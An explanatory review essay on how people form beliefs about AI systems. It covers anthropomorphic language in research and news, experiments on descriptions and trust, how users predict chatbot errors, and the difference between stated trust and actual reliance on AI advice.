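The sense that a machine "knows me" can be partly correct. In 2013 the psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict facts about them. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their statistical model could tell which was which 85% of the time. For one gay and one straight man the figure was 88%, although few gay men had liked pages that were obviously about being gay. Choosing between two such people is easier than judging one person at a time. Gay men are a small minority, so a company that used such a model to label every man would wrongly label many straight men as gay.

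These predictions work by comparing people. If a man likes certain musicians and programmes, the model makes predictions about him from what other men who liked them said about themselves. It needs no access to his thoughts. It can correctly predict something he has told nobody, though it may be wrong if he is unlike those men. Companies also have far more data than likes. Experian, a data company, holds information on 51 million people in the UK for marketing, according to The New World. Vibe stresses that advertising systems track patterns of behaviour rather than named individuals, but this may not reassure a person whose interests a system has worked out correctly.

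So people who believe that their phone listens to them are often right that a company has learned something private, but wrong about how. As a result, they may switch off microphone access for every app but leave on location access and the phone's advertising ID, the code that lets companies recognise the device. Both are among the signals that Vibe lists. Willison argues that people who have resigned themselves to an imaginary threat may ignore the real ones and not campaign for laws against them.

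## Where do people's ideas about machines come from?

People who suspect their phone of listening to them have often drawn that conclusion from an advert they saw. People pick up other ideas about machines from the words engineers use, from news reports and films, and from the way companies design and describe their products. It is easier to show that such material is common than that it changes what anyone believes. Researchers can count phrases in newspapers that describe machines as human-like to learn what readers have come across, but to learn how those phrases affect readers, they need an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions.

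### "The engine knows"

Engineers described machines in mental terms before electronic computers existed. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. In an 1837 paper, unpublished until 1973, he wrote that the likeness between the machine's actions and those of a mind "almost forced upon me the figurative employment of the same terms", and that the alternative was long-winded description. Green quotes the passage in *Was Babbage's Analytical Engine an Instrument of Psychological Research?* By "the engine knows" Babbage meant that one of several possible results had occurred and had moved a part of the machine, which determined how the next calculation would go. A thermostat program "knows" that a room is cold in the same sense.

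Babbage also wrote of "teaching the Engine to foresee", in a passage reproduced in Fourmilab's *The Analytical Engine*. He was describing how the machine would carry tens. Adding 1 to 9,999 changes every digit, and a machine that passes the carry from wheel to wheel needs a separate step for each one. Babbage wanted all the carries to happen at once, and the "foresight" was a mechanism that detected which wheels already stood at 9 and moved them together.

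Other people went further than Babbage. Lady Byron saw a model of his earlier calculating machine in 1833 and called it "the thinking machine" in her diary. He wrote his explanation four years later, so she did not get the idea from that paper, though she may have got it from hearing him talk. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer who wrote up Babbage's lectures, insisted that the Analytical Engine was "not a thinking being". Lady Byron's daughter, Ada Lovelace, translated Menabrea's article and wrote in an added note that the engine could discover which of several things had happened by "feeling about". Green finds the word "feeling" puzzling, but "feeling about" is also ordinary English for groping. Elsewhere in her notes, Lovelace warned that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing at first, then undervalue it when they realize their mistake.

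Green considers whether Babbage let his colleagues make bold claims to attract attention to a project that needed money. He concludes that Babbage did not think the engine was a mind.

### Naming a program "UNDERSTAND"

By the 1970s some AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and complained that a researcher who uses them assumes what he ought to prove. Such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). McDermott suggested calling the program's main loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 understands anything (also recounted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

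Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* describes how McDermott applied the test to a program that represented the fact that happiness is a state of mind:

| Version | What the program stores |
|---|---|
| Original names | IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) |
| One name replaced | IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) |
| Both names replaced | IS-A(G1072, G1073) |

The program works identically in all three versions. The last row shows that the computer only ever had a link between two labels, and readers supplied the rest from their own knowledge of happiness. Programming students make the same mistake when they think that naming a variable "cost" ensures that it holds a cost. McDermott argued that experts also make this mistake about their own work.

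His test shows that a name proves nothing about a program's abilities, but people can discover whether the program lacks them only by trying it on tasks. The test also works better for hand-written programs than for language models, whose weights have no names to replace. Mitchell finds wishful naming today mainly in how people describe and test AI. For example, an IBM executive claimed that the company's Watson system "can read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". Researchers also name tests after the abilities they hope to measure, so a good score sounds like proof of the ability.

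### Human-like words in research and headlines

McDermott argued from examples without counting them. Cheng and colleagues later used AnthroScore, their measure of whether a sentence treats a thing as a "he or she" or an "it", to score about 602,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and another 55,000 from computational linguistics. Scores tended to rise over the years in both collections. The rank correlation between year and score, which would be 1 if every year's score exceeded the last, was 0.54 in the first collection and 0.63 in the second.

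Most of the sentences still treated technology as a thing. In a random sample that the team used to check the measure, the average score was -3.28, or odds of about 27 to one in favour of "it". Some of the human-like wording is hard to avoid, because words such as "learn" are technical terms and part of the field's name.

The team then scored 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, that cited these papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, including those of the papers they cited. Verbs such as "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool" were typical of the highest-scoring headlines. So journalists, or the editors who write headlines, add human-like wording when they report research. Headline scores did not rise significantly over time, but a modest rise would have been hard to detect because the headlines mentioned the technologies on the team's list only about 3,000 times, against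 950,000 in the larger set of abstracts.

These counts cannot show that readers take the words literally. Shardlow and Przybyła (2024), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, see Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's LaMDA model was sentient as part of the same tendency as reporting that describes models in human terms. But they also quote Lemoine as saying that his opinions about LaMDA "are based on my religious beliefs", so his case is poor evidence that researchers' vocabulary makes people believe in AI minds.

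### Does the wording change readers' minds?

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. One of them, Emily Bender, has long criticised such descriptions. The team invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two online health services or two AI tutors, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. The human-like descriptions presented the product as something that thinks, acts independently, has a biological structure such as neurons, or communicates. For each pair, 954 people read the human-like description of one product and the plain description of the other, and chose which product they would trust.

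The wording made almost no difference overall. When people thought about using the products themselves, they chose the human-like description 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The result was the same when they judged which product would work better for users in general.

Some products were exceptions. People leaned towards the human-like wording for personal assistants and recommendation systems, and towards the plain wording for drones in the first of two rounds. The preference for human-like wording for personal assistants remained when the researchers changed the kind of human-like language between rounds, so the product seemed to matter more than the type of wording. But the team compared many products and groups, and a few such differences will appear by chance.

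The plain descriptions sometimes gave people a new wrong idea, because avoiding a technology's usual name can hide what a product is. One description of an email assistant called Cameron used the term "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence". A participant doubted that it would catch every urgent email but added that, with personal data, "I'd trust it more than any AI." Another preferred a legal system because they thought it did not use neural networks, but its description had only replaced that term with "weighted networks".

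*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) reports two experiments on systems that make decisions about people, and concludes that the name a researcher gives such a system can change how participants judge it. People may think of "AI" as a different kind of thing from a "computer program", but replacing "the model decides" with "the model computes" may add little to what they already assume.

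A longer text might have an effect that one short product description did not. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 Americans about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers had edited the articles so that one version said nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read articles about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products, also in two versions.

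Human-like wording had little or no effect on views about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, or whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit "no effect" and "some effect". Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that there is no effect.

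Neither experiment rules out an effect on beliefs about minds. Inie and colleagues asked about trust, and Hou and colleagues' main questions were about AI's consequences. Someone could become more likely to think a model has intentions without answering any of those questions differently. Both teams also measured immediate reactions, so years of reading that AI "thinks" could still influence people.

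### News after ChatGPT

Hou and colleagues included a fifth group of 97 people to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. This group read excerpts from three published articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, and in a short writing task afterwards they described a chatbot in more human terms. These articles differed from the others in content as well as tone, so this result concerns their claims rather than their choice of verbs.

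Warnings of this kind had become much more common. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The study found the articles through Google search, which may favour recent pages, and this could exaggerate the increase.

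The team used software that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes and the role each thing plays in it. If artists warn against AI images, for example, the situation is a warning, the artists are the speakers and the images are the topic. The share of situations that were warnings tripled after the launch. Two people then read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Many of the later sentences concerned fraud and other specific abuses, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

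The researchers counted sentences in which journalists described AI as a thinker or speaker, as in "the AI wrote". The number grew from 190 to 1,011, so readers had more chances to come across such sentences, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. The count includes routine statements that AI can "learn" and misses articles that call a chatbot "she".

Ryazanov and colleagues measured what the sites published but did not survey their readers. Their figures and Hou and colleagues' experiment together make it plausible that news coverage made people more worried about AI. But the coverage could also have followed the worry, since journalists and readers first encountered ChatGPT at the same time.

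### Stories about intelligent machines

Fiction depicted thinking machines long before people could use one. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel. HAL, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, speaks calmly in the first person and kills members of the crew. A viewer who later hears a chatbot say "I'm afraid I can't help with that" can compare it to HAL.

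It is harder to show that such stories cause particular beliefs. If people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of AI, the films may have frightened them, or they may have chosen the films because AI already alarmed them. The metaphors Americans gave for AI in the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues are only weak evidence of fiction's influence. Among the five most common groups, only "robot" gets its name from a story, and a person who says "robot" may be thinking of a factory arm. A fair test would randomly assign people to watch either a film about an intelligent machine or some other film, then ask them weeks later what real systems can do.

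### How companies make machines seem human

A product's design can suggest that it has a mind, even if no one describes it that way. Companies choose a chatbot's name and decide whether it calls itself "I" and whether it speaks aloud. Cheng and colleagues point out that ChatGPT often produced variants of "I am a language model", so it used the first person even when saying it wasn't human. They also note that requests such as "Think step by step" improved models' results on many tasks, so people who wanted better answers had a practical reason to write to the machine as if it could think.

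There is some experimental evidence that a machine's design affects what abilities people think it has. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people generally credit robots and chatbots with more human-like abilities when the machines look human or behave politely. Most of those experiments used imaginary or specially built systems rather than products people already knew.

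Inie and colleagues cite research in which voice assistants led children to overestimate the devices' intelligence and defer to them. In a separate experiment, children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answer to a simple visual task when a group of robots all gave it. This shows that robots can exert social pressure, but a child may go along with a group without thinking that its members have minds.

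The effect of companion apps is especially hard to isolate. An app such as Replika combines friendly conversation with advertising that promises a companion, and lonely people may be more likely to choose it. A customer who thinks the app cares about them could have got the idea from the conversation, the advertising or their own hopes.

### A five-minute message

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of messages about AI by not including a product in their study. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, account of how language models learn from data, and conclusion. Only the middle sections differed, each based on one of Dennett's three stances. One explained how a model generates text, treating it as a machine.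 Another presented language models as tools and described tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups. They called one group "emotional", though it included having intentions and being self-aware.

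| Capacities | Companion video | Average of the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point and left the third unchanged. The effect remained when the researchers removed the five capacities the video mentioned, so participants were not simply repeating what they had heard. The video made people somewhat more open to the idea that a model has intentions or self-awareness, but 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, and most people rated the model as having little of either.

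The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings compared with watching nothing. The companion video made models seem most human, but people who watched it trusted a model's output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 out of 7, against 4.77).

Nine months later the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One denied that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then described it as a popular diving site. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it did not make people follow Theta's answers more often. Agreement with Theta ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups, and differences that small could be due to chance.

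The machine video had a narrower effect. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%, so they were more sensitive to contradictions. They were no better at rejecting false answers that were consistent, which people could rarely recognise as false without knowing the subject.

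Using a chatbot also weakened the companion message. Half the participants rated the chatbot's mental capacities before the factual questions, and half rated them after. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 in the first group and 5.41 in the second. Theta contradicted itself far more often than a good chatbot would, so using a more reliable one might not have weakened the message, and might even have strengthened it.

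## Can people tell in advance what a machine will get right?

The people who watched the machine video caught more of Theta's contradictions, but they were judging answers already on the screen. Before they see any answers, users often have to choose which tasks to give a chatbot and which to do themselves. A mental model helps with that choice only if it predicts where the machine will succeed.

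### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, introduced the term "human generalization function" for how people predict what a system will get right. A person sees the system get one question right or wrong, then revises their estimate of how likely it is to get another question right.

The researchers collected examples through an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would. They ended up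 with 18,972 examples.

People generalised in predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. It predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Failing an easy question also changed people's estimates more than passing it. For example, people barely raise their estimate of a model's ability in chemistry when it gets a basic question about colour right, but they lower it somewhat when it gets the question wrong.

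Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with what eight models could do. Their score was higher when people trusted a model's right answers and doubted its wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they would for someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst (0.379), below the much smaller Alpaca (0.392). GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, but its successes led people to expect too much of it on other questions.

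A more capable model can lead people to more wrong answers, as a simplified case shows. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users who see the second model handle advanced calculus will trust it with basic calculus and get wrong answers, while nobody will ask the first model for calculus at all.

The differences between the models in the strictest test were tiny, and the study used BERT's estimates in place of people's beliefs. Developers have since replaced all eight models. The study is less useful as a guide to any current system than as evidence that a more capable model is not always easier to predict.

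### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose Ana, who runs a shop, sees a chatbot solve a difficult loan calculation. She assumes that it can also add up a month of receipts from photographs, which looks easier. Adding them herself takes 20 minutes, and handing them over takes two. If the chatbot's total is wrong, she will discover this only later and need 100 minutes to sort it out. With p as the chance of a wrong total, her expected cost in minutes is:

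2 + p × 100

She could also spend five minutes comparing the total with her bank statement and redo the sum if they disagree. If that check catches every error, she spends an average of 7 + p × 20 minutes.

| Chance that the total is wrong | Ana does it herself | She delegates without checking | She delegates and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, as she assumes | 20 minutes | 2 | 7 |
| 10% | 20 | 12 | 9 |
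| 30% | 20 | 32 | 13 |

At a 10% error rate, delegating blindly still saves time, though much less than she expects. At 30%, it takes 12 minutes longer than doing the work herself. The break-even point is 18%. If a wrong total ended up in a tax return and took 1,000 minutes to fix, the break-even point would fall to 1.8%, and at a 10% error rate the job would take her 102 minutes on average. An equally wrong guess about the chatbot would therefore lose her time at a 10% error rate only in the tax return case.

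People also delegate tasks to AI when they have almost nothing to gain. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that almost no participants expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet up to 54% did so when given the task. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

### Judging difficulty by human standards

An accountant who can work out a loan can also add up receipts, and people tend to expect the same of a chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They took 414 problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many adults failed each one. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, got 82% right and the adults got 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for the model. Participants still expected the model to do worse on them. As problems became harder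 for humans, participants lowered their predictions for the AI about half as steeply as their predictions for another person, although accurate predictions for the AI would not have fallen at all.

In a further experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human and giving it to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. On problems marked blue, humans were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On green problems, humans were right 23% of the time and the AI still 66%. At the end, participants assigned ten problems of each colour. The expected number of right answers out of 20 is:

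| Assignment | Blue | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for blue, AI for green | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Of these, 55% chose the best split and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the same system as a "black box", 73% found the best split and 15% gave it everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that human-like design makes a machine harder to learn about, because users keep expecting it to have human strengths. In this experiment, refusing the AI altogether would have been a worse mistake than overusing it.

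Projection can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but no sensible person would give the second. Of the parents who saw mistakes of the second kind, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the first kind.

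A newer test found less evidence of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's general rating of how useful AI is to them, so projection may affect people's opinions more than their bids.

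Bids fell as the number of failures rose, but by less than they should have. Someone who expects the tool to work 90% of the time should bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expects 50% should bid up to 25. Actual bids fell only from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five, so participants undervalued the more reliable version most. However, they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about doing that well may have kept their bids low.

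### One opinion for the whole machine

A chatbot does many jobs through one text box, so people's impression of it from one job can affect what they expect of it on the next. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities at different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much such impressions carry over between tasks. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants who ended one task rating the assistant's accuracy ten points higher than others did began the next task with estimates three to four points higher.

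The researchers treat any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard is strict, because real systems that do well on one kind of task often do well on others. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable for a user who knows nothing else about the new task.

In the same study, participants learned after every answer whether the assistant had been right. They adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the correct direction, but only about half as far as probability theory requires. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen four answers. One error should lower the estimate to 3.2 out of 5, or 64%. A typical participant would lower it only to about 72%. Participants then relied largely on these estimates when deciding whether to let the assistant answer for them.

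### Available, compact and aligned

People can predict some complicated systems well. Popowski and colleagues give names to the three conditions that made a feed's ranking predictable in their experiment:

| Condition | Meaning | A ranking that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind | Most uses of "I", "me" and similar words |
| Compact | The ranking follows a single idea, or several that people group into one | A complicated mix of views, likes, reposts, toxicity and factual tone |
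| Aligned | The algorithm applies the idea as the person would | Most likes, with random errors added |

When a ranking met all three conditions, people predicted correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% when it did not. Guessing would give 50%. Even for the least predictable ranking that met all three conditions, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 62% for the most predictable ranking that did not.

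People sometimes predicted well with the wrong theory. One woman put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Post length happened to correlate with that ratio in this set, but her rule would have failed on a different one.

Popowski and colleagues did not test chatbots, and they warn that predicting a system's errors may take a different kind of understanding from predicting its usual behaviour. A chatbot can meet all three conditions when its job is narrow. Most people could predict how it would sort posts into political and non-political ones, because the distinction is familiar and they would sort most posts the same way.

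A chatbot's errors seem to meet none of these conditions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how small changes in the phrasing, length or formatting of a request can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Few users would think of formatting as a cause, so the explanation is not available. No single idea explains all the failures, so the pattern is not compact. And as with the mathematics problems, what is hard for a model may differ from what is hard for a person, so the two are not aligned.

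Greater accuracy makes a machine easier to predict overall, but it doesn't by itself help people predict failures. If a chatbot answers 95% of someone's questions correctly, they can predict its performance correctly 95% of the time by always expecting a right answer, but they will not predict any of the failures.

### Judging the answer once it arrives

Users who cannot predict an error might still recognise one when they read it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 Americans to read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was correct. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

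On the exam questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right one higher about 59% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally never see, identified the right one about 75% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

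In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence but did not make people better at spotting wrong answers. A paragraph explaining how the chatbot reached its total will therefore reassure Ana whether or not the total is right. People judged the answers more accurately when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

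### Does experience correct the picture?

Someone who works with a system for long enough might learn where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Bansal and colleagues, describes an ideal mental model as a rule that separates the cases where a person should trust the AI from those the person should handle alone. The line between these cases is the system's error boundary. If a program that inspects machine parts erred only on small blue ones, a worker could learn this quickly and check those parts by hand. Bansal and colleagues report that knowing the error boundary can greatly improve how well people and AI perform together.

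To learn what a system will get right, people need to find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI advice and found that participants were told the correct answer after each case in only ten. In those ten, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than whichever was better alone, while in the rest they tended to do slightly worse. The evidence for this difference is tentative, and no study assigned feedback at random, but it suggests that many experiments underestimate how well people could use AI if they had a chance to learn.

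Everyday chatbot use often gives people no chance to learn from a machine's mistakes. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 conversations and found that 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Some users may have noticed and left, but those who did not notice would have counted the failure as a success. When the researchers replaced the old replies with ones from newer models, failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible. A user of a better model therefore gets fewer wrong answers but also has fewer chances to learn to recognise them.

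Skill with chatbots seems to help. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 86% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, against 22% among the most fluent. The most fluent users pushed back and refined their requests more often. They also had failures in 64% of cases, against 24% for the least fluent. Multiplying these figures gives invisible failures in about 14% of cases for the most fluent and 21% for the least, a smaller gap than the one between 22% and 86%.

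Bansal and colleagues warned in 2019 that updating a model can break a user's sense of when to trust it, even if the new version is more accurate overall. In the parts example, an update might fix the errors on small blue parts but introduce errors on large red ones, which the worker has learned not to check. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that the joint performance of people and AI has dropped substantially after updates and recovered only as users adjusted. It adds that some users may defer to the new version because they assume it is better.

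*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes complaints from chatbot users after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, when they found that their usual ways of phrasing requests no longer worked as well. OpenAI had described the new model as an improvement, and on average it may have been. But these users had learned from experience with GPT-4o, and some of what they had learned was wrong for GPT-5.

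Outdated experience can also make people too pessimistic. Someone who saw a chatbot make an arithmetic mistake in 2023 may still do every sum by hand. If they rarely use chatbots, they will see little evidence that chatbots have improved, and if they revise their estimates as slowly as Biswas and colleagues' participants did, a few correct answers will not change their mind.

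## Do beliefs about how a machine works change how far people trust it?

Whether Ana gives her receipts to a chatbot depends on more than how accurate she thinks it is. She might add them up herself because the tax return matters, even if she thinks highly of the chatbot, or use one she doubts because the shop opens in ten minutes. Researchers studying whether people's ideas about machines affect trust can look at what people say about a machine or what they do with its answers, and the two often differ.

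### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system whose behaviour they can't be sure of, and reliance is a choice to act on what the system produces. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Questionnaires measure trust, while experiments in which people can accept or reject a machine's answer measure reliance. Chat logs show what users type next, but seldom what they believe or later decide.

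More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, eight of them right, and two people each follow eight. One ignores the two wrong answers. The other ignores two right answers and follows both wrong ones. They rely on the chatbot equally often, but only the first has calibrated trust. Some features that seem helpful increase trust or reliance without calibrating it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on a machine's advice without improving their decisions, and others in which citations raised trust even though the sources gave weak support.

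### Thinking, feeling and taking advice

Colombatto and colleagues measured both trust and reliance in a study of 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. They preregistered the study, recording their main analyses before collecting the data. In one task, participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch to it. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how good it was.

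In the other task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how conscious ChatGPT is and how capable it is of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness and fear. On average, they gave ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent more often gave up their own answer when it disagreed with them. Among those who thought it felt almost nothing, people who rated its intelligence 25 points higher (a typical difference) switched in about 8 percentage points more of the disagreements. People who thought it could feel more tended to switch less often, though this link was weaker. The researchers suggest that people may expect a machine with emotions to be volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts.

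People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of it. The correlation with switching was -0.10, and the data were about 50 times more probable if there was no link than if there was a positive one. From the questionnaire alone, a researcher might have concluded that believing AI is conscious leads people to follow its advice. The questionnaire still had some value, since people who said they trusted ChatGPT on this task did switch more often (0.58).

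The study shows little about whether participants trusted the advice the right amount. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and participants' first answers 62.7%, so when the two disagreed, each was right about half the time. Switching therefore hardly changed participants' accuracy, which ended at 63.1%. But the advice was presented as ChatGPT's, and the real ChatGPT would probably have known most of these populations. Participants kept their own answer in 42% of disagreements, so those who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, if anything, trusted it too little.

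These links are all correlations, because the researchers measured people's beliefs without changing them. Someone who simply likes AI might both rate its intelligence highly and accept its answers. The questions were also about populations, a topic where a machine can seem intelligent enough to help without seeming to have feelings. Colombatto and colleagues note that whether a machine seems capable of emotion may matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health.

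### Experiments that change the belief

To show that a belief affects trust, an experiment has to change the belief. Chen, Kim and colleagues did this with videos and measured reliance. Their companion video raised people's ratings of a model's reasoning and memory by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but those people followed the invented chatbot Theta no more often than other participants did.

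This result is only weak evidence against Colombatto and colleagues' finding. Half a point on that scale is roughly 9 points on a scale from 1 to 100. If their correlation reflected cause and effect, a rise of 9 points would increase switching by less than 3 percentage points, and the groups in the video experiment differed by about that much through chance alone. Believing that a model is intelligent may well make people rely on it more, but nobody has yet shown this in an experiment that changed the belief enough to test it.

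Older experiments tested whether people trust a machine more when it seems more human. Colombatto and colleagues cite work in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, though none of these made it drive better. Cohn and colleagues studied the same question for language models in *Believing anthropomorphism* (2024). Shi, Xiao and colleagues review research on such cues in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026). They write that human-like voices, the word "I" and an empathic manner make information seem more accurate and less risky, even when its quality is the same.

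Design can change how much people say they trust a machine, but these effects don't show which belief matters, because a voice can make a machine seem cleverer, kinder and more familiar all at once. The effects on behaviour may also be smaller. Earlier research cited by Colombatto and colleagues found that human-likeness affected stated trust more than reliance, which depended more on how accurate the advice was. Changing only the words that describe a product may do little even to stated trust, as Inie and colleagues found.

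Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which stories about AI usually combine. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Reading that it was sentient did more to make people see a mind in it and include AI in their moral concern, while reading that it was autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Sentience also made the AI seem autonomous, more than autonomy made it seem sentient, so people who hear that a machine has feelings may also assume that it makes its own decisions.

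The descriptions caused these differences, but the reactions did not include trust or reliance. People who feel threatened by AI don't necessarily rely on it less, since someone can find AI as a whole threatening and still ask a chatbot for a recipe.

In Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, 115 people had more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmer chatbots, and those that seemed to grasp what the user was thinking, were rated higher on both trust and human-likeness. More competent chatbots were rated higher on trust but not on human-likeness. People can therefore trust a chatbot more because it seems competent, without seeing it as more like a person.

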